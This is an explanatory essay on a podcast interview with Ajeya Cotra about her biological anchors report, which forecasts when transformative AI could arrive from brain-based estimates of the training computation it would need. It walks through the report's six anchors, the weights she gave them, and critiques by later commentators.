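# AXRP episode 7.5: Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative AI from biological anchors

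## The conversation and the question it tries to answer

Episode 7.5 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP) is an interview about when artificial intelligence might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. "X-risk" means existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The host, Daniel Filan, interviews Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds work on AI risk among other causes. AXRP released the episode on 28 May 2021 without audio, as a transcript, because there was a problem with the recording (AXRP, 2021).

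The conversation is about a report Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. The "anchors" are biological quantities, such as the computing power of a human brain, that she uses to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently powerful AI system. The report comes with a model, part Python program and part spreadsheet, that readers can alter. Several times in the interview, Cotra enters a new number and reads out how the probabilities change.

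The report was still a draft when they spoke. When Cotra released it in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were still changing, that there might be errors, and that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She also asked readers not to spread its key graphics on social media. When Filan asked about a final version, Cotra had no date to offer. After so long on the report she was "very, very sick of it", and making it official would have meant more rounds of consultation than she thought worthwhile. She also worried, though less than some people she respects, that a version that looked too slick might catch on among technology people on Twitter and draw more investment into making AI capable, which would bring transformative AI sooner.

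### What counts as transformative

Cotra defines transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She makes this concrete in terms of economic growth. The world economy now doubles roughly every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it double every two and a half years, raising annual growth from a little under 3% to about 32%.

The term was already in use at Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it more loosely. An AI system would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some world-changing technology. It would also qualify if it could do the work behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of world wages, at about the cost of hiring people, or if it were a surveillance or weapons technology that itself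 drove a transition on that scale. He wanted a term less restrictive than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because a system might transform the world while lacking many human abilities. Cotra's growth test is easier to check than his list but narrower, because a leap in surveillance could transform politics without speeding up the economy.

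Filan points out that a definition based only on impact doesn't specify what the program is or does, which could leave a forecaster unsure what she is forecasting. Cotra agrees that the definition isn't concrete, but she thinks this is useful when she is explaining what Open Philanthropy cares about, because people otherwise get stuck on whether the system will be one unified program or many, or whether it counts if it can't love. She says she and her colleagues use more specific pictures when thinking about strategy.

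The whole forecast is based on one of those pictures, the *transformative model*, which is a single trained model that would have the impact in the definition if it were copied and used everywhere. Cotra has in mind something like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, but far more general. If such a model were released into the world of 2020, the economy would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. The model would need to automate a wide variety of tasks, including many that people do, but it could be superhuman at some and have gaps at others. She thinks it could be somewhat less capable than a person overall and still have that impact. She uses the date when someone could afford to train such a model as a proxy for the date of transformative AI. She doesn't claim that events will go that way, and she gives reasons why the true date could be earlier or later.

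### The computing terms

Cotra measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP (a floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a machine's speed, the number of those steps it performs each second. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to do that much computation.

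An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^23 is eight orders of magnitude more than 10^15. Cotra's estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs is so uncertain that it spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

These programs are neural networks. A network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion), and training sets their values. The parameters start out random. The network makes a guess about an example and is then shown the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that a similar guess would be slightly better next time. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats using a million labelled photographs. Nobody has to write down what a dog looks like, but the training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

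A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's size, training data, training computation and performance. Researchers can use one to estimate how much computation it would take to train a much larger model before anyone builds it. Cotra relies heavily on such estimates because a brain-sized model would have been far larger than any that existed in 2020.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives two reasons for counting computation rather than ideas or data in its 2022 guide to the report. Computation has a standard unit, which "algorithms" and "data" lack. Also, many of the network designs that succeeded in the 2010s had been around for decades and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power. That history is decent evidence that computation has been a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that it will be the last one. Cotra acknowledges that her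 model makes a large assumption here, which is that some amount of computation within her vast range would be enough for researchers who had it today to work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. She says a reader who gives that assumption only a 10% chance should never get a probability above 10% from her model for any date this century.

### From brain-sized computers to the cost of finding a program

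Cotra recalls an earlier tradition, from the 1990s, of forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power. She associates it with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Forecasters in this tradition estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then used the falling price of computing to predict when a machine that fast would cost only, say, $1,000 or $10,000. They expected AGI at around that time.

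The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose name Cotra may have been trying to recall, worked through a version in detail. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. That is 10^14 instructions per second, about a tenth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Cotra uses as her central figure for the brain, though an instruction and a FLOP aren't quite the same thing.

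Moravec also argued that the machine must be cheap. The best supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody would devote one to imitating a single human when they could hire any of millions of people inexpensively. *When will computer hardware*, his paper from the same year, predicted that hardware matching the brain would reach cheap machines in the 2020s.

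Cotra says that forecasts of this kind tended to put AGI somewhere between 2010 and 2030. She thinks that was too early because they treated hardware as nearly the whole problem. A computer fast enough to run a human mind is of little use without the right program, which someone has to find. Her report adds an estimate of how much computation that search would take. She says others may have discussed this briefly in public, but she considers hers the first thorough treatment.

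With present methods, the search is done by training, which means running the model on an immense number of examples, so it can cost far more than the hardware. The older forecasters were waiting for a machine that cost a few thousand dollars. Karnofsky's summary estimates that training a model ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks where each attempt takes days to months of thinking, would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars as of 2021. This is at the demanding end of the range Cotra considers, and some of her other estimates are far cheaper.

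Cotra had noticed that people tended to think either that brain-sized computers were already affordable, so AGI would come any day now, or that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) could never get there, so AGI must be 70 years off. Given how little anyone knew, she thought each person should spread their probabilities more widely. The addition also gave a reason to put a good deal of probability on the decades in between, because the search would take much more computation than running one brain, but not hopelessly more.

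### The calculation and its headline date

Cotra's forecast is the date when the computation someone can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, reaches the amount that training a transformative model would have required in 2020. For any given year the test is:

money spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ 2020 training requirement

The left side grows as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and researchers learn to do the same training with less arithmetic. Cotra uses a single forecast value per year for each of those three quantities. The right side is fixed, but she doesn't know its value, so she gives it a probability distribution built from six estimates. The chance that training is affordable by a given year is the share of that distribution below that year's value of the left side.

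Some invented round numbers show how this works. Suppose that in some future year a company will spend $10^10 on one training run, and a dollar buys 10^19 FLOP. That comes to 10^29 FLOP. If algorithms have become ten times more efficient since 2020, the run does the work of 10^30 FLOP at 2020 standards. If Cotra thinks there is a 25% chance that 10^30 or less is enough, the forecast for that year is 25%. (Her actual model is a little more complicated, because she lets algorithms improve at different rates for different estimates of the requirement.)

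In the interview, Cotra gives 2053 as the median, the year by which the probability reaches one half, and says she rounds it to about 2050. Written accounts of the report differ slightly. Epoch AI and Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) both give 50% by 2052, while Karnofsky gives roughly 50% by 2055. The report's own figure seems to be 2052. Cotra was probably quoting from memory or from a slightly different version of the spreadsheet, whose numbers she had said were still changing. A difference of a year or so doesn't matter, and Epoch AI says she chose 2050 to avoid signalling too much precision.

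The spread matters more than the midpoint. Epoch AI lists a 10% chance by 2031 and about 78% by 2100, and Cotra describes herself as uncertain between 10 years and 80 years. Asked whether people should have been very uncertain before her report, she says yes, and that they should be very uncertain after it too. (By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.)

### What Open Philanthropy wanted to know

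Cotra says the most important question was whether there was a compelling case that transformative AI had a "tens of percent" chance of arriving within the next 10 to 20 years. A funder doesn't need to know the exact year.

Karnofsky had committed Open Philanthropy to a similar forecast in his 2016 post. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and called this view moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10% by 2036, which is where the date in the interview comes from. Cotra admits that 2036 is a little arbitrary.

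Karnofsky wrote that without that number, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called the cause a larger "bet" for that year than any other focus area, though not necessarily in money. He thought the existing surveys of experts collected off-the-cuff answers, and he saw little value in older extrapolations of when computers would match the brain. He based his estimate mostly on a large number of undocumented conversations, above all with three young researchers who were also friends, and he said outright that he could not expect to convince readers with it.

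Cotra's report was meant to supply the missing case. She says it was relevant to persuasion as well as to decisions, because Open Philanthropy wanted to bring other people on board, and "it might well be soon, we can't rule it out" is a poor way to do that. A plausible story of how transformative AI could arrive in the next 10 to 20 years would justify spending more on AI than on other existential risks, and more on existential risks than on other causes. It would also justify more opinionated spending, because there would be a fair chance that funders already know which institutions will build the system and what kind of network they will use.

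Filan asks what would have happened if Cotra had found a plausible story for transformative AI arriving in 40 to 80 years, but none for the next 30. Cotra replies that this would have changed Open Philanthropy's priorities more than her real finding did, because the organisation was already betting on the shorter possibility. It would have talked much less about AI and put more into slow, broad projects, such as work with high-school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and education in rationality and effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). The people worth reaching would have been those whose children might become AI researchers in 25 or 30 years, rather than current machine-learning researchers.

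Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 20%, above Karnofsky's 10%. The report therefore supported what its funder already suspected and was already doing. That doesn't make it wrong, and Cotra published her inputs for anyone to change, but it is relevant to judging the report. The model is also an awkward fit for its purpose, because the decision depended on the chance that transformative AI arrives soon, while Cotra says she trusts the median most.

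The last part of the interview turns from forecasting to Cotra's other work. She wants researchers to practise supervising "narrowly superhuman" models, which already outperform many people at some fuzzy task such as giving legal advice. In the legal case, researchers would try to find out how non-lawyers could get honest and fully helpful answers from the model. She also wants agreed warning signs, such as a model reaching a measured level of skill at AI research, that would lead developers to trigger safety clauses or pause a project.

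## Six estimates of the computation needed for training

### The speed of the brain

All six estimates use a figure for how fast a brain computes, which Cotra considers the most important input in the model. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith investigated it in a separate report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what hardware someone who already had the brain's "software" would need to run it at human speed.

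The central argument Cotra gave Filan is based on the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each fires about once a second. If one firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 FLOP, the synapses together perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. Brain cells (neurons) also process signals, but there are only about a thousandth as many neurons as synapses. Their internal processing would make up most of the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse.

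Many people find this too simple. They think the brain is so impressive and so poorly understood that it must do a lot of computation nobody has counted yet. Carlsmith went through many possible sources of this extra computation, talked to experts, and judged most of the sources implausible. Cotra is happy to use his conclusions, though she expects readers to differ a great deal.

In his summary, which Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith says that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance. He gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21, which is a million times as much. In the full report, now on Coefficient Giving's website, he explains that his median of about 10^15 is for running one particular type of brain model and isn't meant as the brain's one true speed.

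### Why the model is larger than the brain

Cotra assumes that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. The model can be somewhat less capable than a person, which reduces the computation needed by a factor of ten. But the things people design tend to be worse than what evolution produces, and she thinks this increases it by a factor of about a hundred.

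Cotra compares cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves. An eye has many more "pixels" than a camera, is smaller, and takes far less energy to make. Solar panels are better than leaves at turning sunlight into energy but much more expensive to manufacture, so which is better depends on what one measures. When Filan asked how evolution could beat intelligent designers, Cotra replied that a tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a hundred years, while evolution had billions of years.

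David Schneider-Joseph objected to this step in a comment that Scott Alexander later highlighted in *Open Thread 422* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The adjustment is supposed to reflect the state of machine learning in 2020, but solar panels, dialysis machines (compared with kidneys) and the power consumption of a graphics chip have little to do with learning algorithms. The same comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

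Cotra partly anticipated this objection. In the interview she calls her method "kind of timeless" and says that someone could have made the basic argument about the brain in 1950. She replies that the comparisons do change over time, because a camera from 1960 would have looked worse beside an eye. She also made her distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would change little. Her report also compares some AI systems of the time directly with animals, which is closer to what the adjustment needs. The objection is still a good one, because better cameras don't show how much learning algorithms have improved, and a wide distribution allows for a mistaken centre without correcting it.

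A mistake here also grows in the next step. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reckons that a tenfold change in the model's speed changes its training cost about a hundredfold, because a faster model usually has more parameters and so needs more data. (TAI is transformative AI.)

### The neural network anchors

Three of the six estimates, the neural network anchors, assume a model of this speed trained by roughly the methods of 2020. They share one formula:

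training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the model's speed in FLOP per *subjective second*. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* defines it, this is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model it is however long three or four words take.
- H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before it gets feedback that counts as one data point.
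- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that Cotra estimates from scaling laws and theory. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train P parameters.

Cotra estimates P from F. An ordinary network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. She thinks a model would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reaction times. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, towards the upper end, because researchers would try to limit the number of parameters to save data. Dividing 10^16 by 30 gives about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

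Theory suggests that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1. To estimate the constants, Cotra also relied on Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 measurements of language models. In a worked example, she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

(3×10^14)^0.8 is about 3.8×10^11. Multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5×10^14 data points, and multiplying by 10^16 gives about 6.5×10^30 FLOP for every second of H. If H is one second, training takes roughly 10^31 FLOP. If H is a year, or about 3×10^7 seconds, training the same model takes about 2×10^38 FLOP because feedback takes that much longer to arrive.

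Cotra divides the possible values of H into three ranges, and each range is one anchor.

| Anchor | Range of H | Middle of the range | Formula with central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2×10^32 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2×10^35 FLOP | 3×10^34 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2×10^38 FLOP | 10^38 FLOP |

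Cotra's medians are lower than simple multiplication gives, by a factor of about 20 for the short horizon, presumably because she combines probability distributions rather than single values. Epoch AI gives slightly different medians (10^32, 3×10^34 and 10^37). These differences are small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons.

### What counts as one data point

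Cotra thinks a transformative model could need any horizon from one second to several years, where the horizon is how long the model must act before it gets feedback. In her four examples, a language model predicts the next word and gets feedback immediately, so each word is a data point. A model playing the strategy game StarCraft might play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. Someone working on a hard textbook problem might spend an hour on it before checking the answer. An animal lives for years before it has reproduced or failed to, and for evolution that whole life is one data point.

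Cotra's argument for a timescale of years starts from how slowly neural networks learn. She notes that professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. To transform the economy, a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubts that researchers can write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, so training would have to find one, a process called meta-learning. Evolution probably found ours by selecting animals over many generations. By analogy, it might take months or years of a model's experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

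She also gives reasons why H could be much shorter. People can reward a step that looks promising without waiting for the outcome, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. Long plans may consist of short pieces of reasoning that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. The long-term part of a skill may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat strong human players mainly through fast tactics, and its whole-game strategy was mediocre.

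Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q = 0.8 and 4.4 years when q = 0.2. Cotra leaned towards long horizons when she began the project but was very unsure by the end.

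Filan thought the idea sounded like noise in the feedback, which researchers had already studied. Cotra said machine learning researchers tend to call both noise, but she separates noisy feedback from delayed feedback. Suppose an image classifier is told whether it was right only half the time, at random. It needs more images, but it can process them all at once. Now suppose a robot has to walk to the kitchen, make a pot of coffee and pour a cup before anyone can judge whether it succeeded. The feedback may be perfectly clear, but the robot has to take the steps in order.

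Filan then asked why this matters if Cotra only wants the total amount of computation. She replied that she is willing to assume that future tasks will be about as noisy as those behind the scaling laws, but not that their horizons will be as short. Horizons had already grown from about seven seconds in the Atari games of 2015 to several minutes in the strategy games of 2020, so extending the old trend would probably give too low an estimate of the computation needed.

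Effective horizon length is also different from the "time horizon" made well known by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. As David Rein explained in AXRP's episode 47 (2026), METR's researchers time people on tasks that take from a few seconds to eight or ten hours, then find the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula, which allows other success rates. METR measures what a finished model can do, in human working time, while Cotra's H describes how often a model gets feedback during training. A model that learned from feedback on every word could, in principle, complete a task that takes a person all day.

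Alexander conflates the two in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He argues that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. That doesn't follow, because the short-horizon anchor is an estimate of the computation needed to train a brain-sized model on frequent feedback, and smaller models that fall short of AGI don't refute it.

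### Testing the horizon

Filan asked what could change her mind within five years, and Cotra proposed an experiment with a puzzle game such as *Baba Is You*. She supposes that good players take about an hour to solve a level, and that the game gives no score until they succeed. Researchers would train a model on a large number of levels, which might be hard to find, and measure the computation used. If it matched the formula's prediction for a horizon of 30 minutes to an hour, the formula would look right. If training took far less, she would put a lot more weight on the short-horizon estimate.

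Her report estimates the cost of training something similar, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a one-hour horizon and a model between the size of a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3×10^9 parameters and a speed of 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 2×10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on training a model to play games.

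Later work addresses parts of this question, but none of it is quite the experiment Cotra described. In 2023 researchers measured scaling laws for models that learn by trial and error, using Dota 2, a set of simpler games and a toy task built from images of handwritten digits. In the toy task, they found that changing the horizon mostly affected the multiplier in the scaling law rather than the exponent. That supports the form of Cotra's formula, in which H is a multiplier, but we can't tell from a toy task how large H would be for a transformative model.

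*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* critiques that point. It accepts as more likely than not that data should grow in proportion to parameters, but argues that the multiplier for horizon length is still hard to estimate. One method is to measure scaling laws on the task itself, but nobody can yet do this for a transformative task. The other is to reason from how long the feedback takes, but training on easier or related tasks first can make feedback time a poor guide to the computation needed.

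Recent experiments with language models suggest that such shortcuts work. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, covers Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and navigating websites. Longer tasks were harder to train on, because the model had more chances to go wrong and it was less clear which decisions had mattered. Training improved when the researchers bundled several steps into one action or set subgoals. Models trained on short tasks could also often handle longer ones with no further training. Another group chained short problems into long ones, rewarded only the final answer, and increased the length as training went on. This improved performance on much harder problems of kinds the models hadn't been trained on.

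However, theoretical evidence suggests that when only the final outcome earns a reward, the reward can carry exponentially less information about early steps as the number of steps grows. A long horizon might then require even more computation than Cotra's formula implies, unless someone supplies feedback along the way.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's total research computation from 2018 to 2025 with the time horizons METR measured for its models, and finds that the two grew at nearly the same rate. This resembles Cotra's formula, in which ten times the horizon requires ten times the computation, but it isn't a reliable test of the formula, because OpenAI also changed the size of its models and its training methods over those years, and METR's horizon isn't H. On balance the experiments favour shorter horizons than Cotra's argument from evolution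 suggests, but they don't establish how much shorter.

### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The other three anchors come from different biological quantities. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up. Cotra puts the time from birth to peak productivity at about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. The idea is that researchers might work out how to write down a baby's learning algorithm and let it learn the rest as quickly as a child does.

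Cotra raises the 10^24 figure by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason is that models already need far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, took in about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also be born knowing things that a model would have to learn, such as roughly what a face looks like. And human technology seems to lag further behind nature in the cost of making things than in the cost of running them, and training is more like manufacturing. The median rises again, to about 10^28, when she gives less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020.

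The genome anchor uses the neural network formula with a different number of parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so Cotra sets P at 7.5×10^8, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than before. She keeps F at 10^16 and assumes a horizon of between 1 and 32 years, because a genome's fitness depends on a whole life. Her median is about 3×10^33 FLOP. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, which is a much smaller search than going through all possible large brains. Filan struggled to see how a single network could have so few parameters and do so much computation. Cotra said it could instead be a two-stage system, in which a small model specifies how a large one develops, and admitted that both versions are "kind of weird".

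The evolution anchor supposes that training would take as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed. Cotra estimates that the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. (In the interview she says 1.2 billion years, which would only double the figure.) For most of that time our ancestors were probably tiny, so she models them on nematodes, small worms whose nervous systems she puts at about 10^4 FLOP/s each. With 10^21 of them alive at any time, they perform 10^25 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^41 FLOP. Alexander's 2026 post gives 10^45, which is ten thousand times Cotra's figure and seems to be a slip. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reaches upper bounds of 2×10^40 and 6×10^40 from the energy that animals and their brains consume. Both are close to her figure, given how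 rough these estimates are.

Nuño Sempere raises a more basic problem in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Cotra counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Neurons fire in response to an environment, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate that too. Sempere doesn't know how much computation this would add, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude.

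Cotra had considered the computation needed to simulate environments, in a passage that Sempere quotes. She points out that running a video game takes about as much computation as running the model that plays it, and she sees no reason for the computation needed for environments to grow faster than that needed for models. That is reasonable for training a model in a game, but much less so for rerunning the history of life, where nobody knows how much of the physical world the simulation could leave out. In conversation with Sempere, the forecaster Misha Yagudin questioned whether she means a literal rerun. Her report describes the hypothesis as one in which our methods are about as efficient as natural selection, which doesn't require simulating every part of the natural environment. She also thought that researchers could easily improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations,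 but she left the anchor at 10^41, partly to make up for computation she hadn't counted. If Sempere is right about how much computation is missing, 10^41 is too low to serve as a safe upper limit, but the other five estimates don't depend on it.

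## How Cotra weighted the estimates, and whether biology is a fair guide

Cotra's six medians run from about 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor to 10^41 for the evolution anchor, so the forecast depends on how much a reader believes each one. She combines them by giving each a probability. She told Filan that choosing these probabilities was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that almost all the criticism she had received was about it. Critics told her that the lifetime anchor would work, or that nothing smaller than the evolution anchor would, but they rarely disputed where she had placed an anchor.

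### The weights

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None is enough | – | 10% | 100% |

Cotra started with the highest estimate, the evolution anchor. She gave a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough, leaving 10% for the possibility that training would take more than any anchor allows. She could see a case for raising that 10% to 25%, but not to 50%. One of her reasons was that AI had already made progress on abilities that evolution selected for, such as recognising objects, with far less computation than evolution used. By her estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution,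 yet the program could do much more than the first jellyfish-like animals.

Cotra then gave 80% to the long-horizon anchor or something that needs less compute. She treats that anchor as a cautious default because it assumes a network somewhat larger than the brain, ordinary scaling, feedback only after months or years, and no shortcuts. She gives the medium horizon more weight than any other single anchor. She thinks shortcuts could plausibly cut a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to hours or days, while reaching seconds or minutes would take a factor of 100,000 or more. She gives the short horizon 20% because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute.

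Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She told Filan it would need "a real break from how machine learning works", because models always take longer to learn a task than people do. Some people had argued to her that learning to be a complete human would be different, since the lessons would come in the right order and the model would eventually take over its own learning. She gave their judgement some weight but didn't believe the argument.

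Cotra doubts the genome anchor because researchers don't build models that do so much computation with so few parameters. She also checked it against mice. A mouse's genome is about as long as ours, so the anchor implies that someone could train a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does for about $2.25 million, compared with $200 million for an ordinary network. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this quickly, which is hard to explain if training one would have cost so little.

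As a check, Cotra tried weighting all six anchors equally, and then only the three neural network anchors equally. Neither changed the result much. Filan asked whether that was also true of the early years, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy. Cotra conceded that equal weights on all six gave quite different chances of transformative AI in the next 5 and 10 years, though the chance within 30 years was similar.

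The table shows why. If 10% stays on "none", equal weights give each anchor 15%. The running total still passes 50% at the medium horizon, so the median hardly moves. But the lifetime anchor's share triples, and that anchor contributes most to the chance of a very early date, so the check gives no reassurance about the near-term odds.

Cotra gradually lowers the weight on "none" from 10% to 3% by 2100, to allow for breakthroughs, and divides the difference among the anchors in proportion to their weights. When she kept it at 10% in the spreadsheet, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 fell from about 80% to 70%, and the probabilities for the early years changed little. The anchors' weights relative to one another stay fixed throughout. She told Filan that someone could model breakthroughs by changing those relative weights, for example by giving the lifetime anchor a 5% chance of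 working in 2020 and 50% by 2080. But she would have had to make up the numbers, and she didn't think this was important.

### Why hadn't anyone done it already?

Cotra also assigns less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She thinks someone would very probably have trained a transformative model already if it cost a million dollars. At a cost of $30 billion, she does not count the absence of such a model as evidence either way. Her reasoning is a mild version of the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that investors quickly find and use up obvious bargains.

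In her report, Cotra applies this to each anchor's probability curve. She sets the probability to about zero below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, which cost around $1 million. She leaves the curve unchanged above 10^27 FLOP. Between the two, the discount shrinks with each factor of ten, so 10^25 FLOP keeps roughly half its probability. The lifetime anchor loses about 30% of its probability and the short horizon anchor about 10%, and she allows for those losses when she sets the weights. The other anchors lose less than 5%.

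In a related argument about gradual progress, Cotra says that if a transformative model were already that cheap, somewhat weaker models should have been making a lot of money. The economy would also have to jump from 3% growth to 30% without passing through the rates in between.

Filan pointed out that spending $30 billion isn't worth it for someone who thinks the result could cause an existential catastrophe. Cotra replied that she doesn't expect the relevant actors to be that altruistic. The stronger objection comes from people who expect transformative AI within about five years and think she trusts markets too much and is ruling out their view in advance. She admitted that she "sort of" is, though not absolutely.

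I think they have a point. A company will only spend a billion dollars on a training run if it has some reason to expect success, and the scaling measurements that Cotra relies on were only published in 2020. The lack of such runs shows what companies believed at the time, which is weaker evidence about what would have worked. The argument is much stronger for a million-dollar run, because many groups could have tried that on a hunch.

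Cotra thinks her date would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, without this argument and her expectation of gradual progress. The cuts to the curves seem too small to account for that. Undoing them would add about four percentage points to the anchors that require less compute. Around the middle of her forecast, the probability rises by about two points a year, so the median would move roughly two years earlier. Presumably the rest would come from giving those anchors more weight.

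### What the forecast takes for granted

All of this depends on Cotra's premise that some amount of computation in the biological range would be enough. As she told Filan, a reader who gives the premise a 10% chance can never get a forecast above 10%. Cotra gives it 90%, so if that reader kept her relative weights, they would get about a ninth of each of her figures. Her 20% for 2036 would become about 2%, and her 50% for the early 2050s about 6%.

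Such a reader thinks AI needs new ideas, no matter how much hardware is available. Cotra thinks new ideas may well come, and that transformative AI would then arrive sooner than she estimates, but she doesn't think progress depends on them.

Even if the premise is true, the date when someone can afford to train one transformative model is only a stand-in for the date of transformative AI. It could be too late, because a collection of specialised models, perhaps combined with hand-written programs, might transform the economy first. It could also be too early, because researchers might have the computation but lack the data or the training environments. Cotra thinks these errors are considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty within her forecasting model.

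Filan raised another possible delay. A run of 10^30 FLOP on a computer doing 10^20 FLOP/s would take 10^10 seconds, or about 300 years, so a company could afford the computation long before it finished. Cotra answered that a company can spread the work over many more machines. If a model needs 100 million data points, it often works best to process 100,000 of them at once and take only 1,000 steps in sequence. She thinks this would probably work for the anchors that need less computation. She is less sure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons, where the delay might push the late end of her forecast even later.

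### Why biology, and not AI's own record?

Filan asked why Cotra didn't simply extrapolate from what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today. She calls this "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" and objects that the answer depends on what goes on the vertical axis. She had heard some people say that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI must be 1,000 years away. Others say AI has solved vision, hearing, language and movement, so someone only has to combine them, which might take a couple of years. The axis could also run from bee to fish to bird to primate, or from baby to toddler to schoolchild. These axes give radically different dates, and she thinks most people pick one and become overconfident.

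Filan wondered whether the anchors add false precision, and whether forecasters should instead stay as uncertain about the date as AI's own record leaves them. Cotra disagreed. She widens her distribution beyond the model's output because the model could be wrong, but she doesn't think spreading the probability evenly between one year and 1,000 years would be more accurate. The anchors replace an endless argument about the axis with something a little more measurable, which she considers informative.

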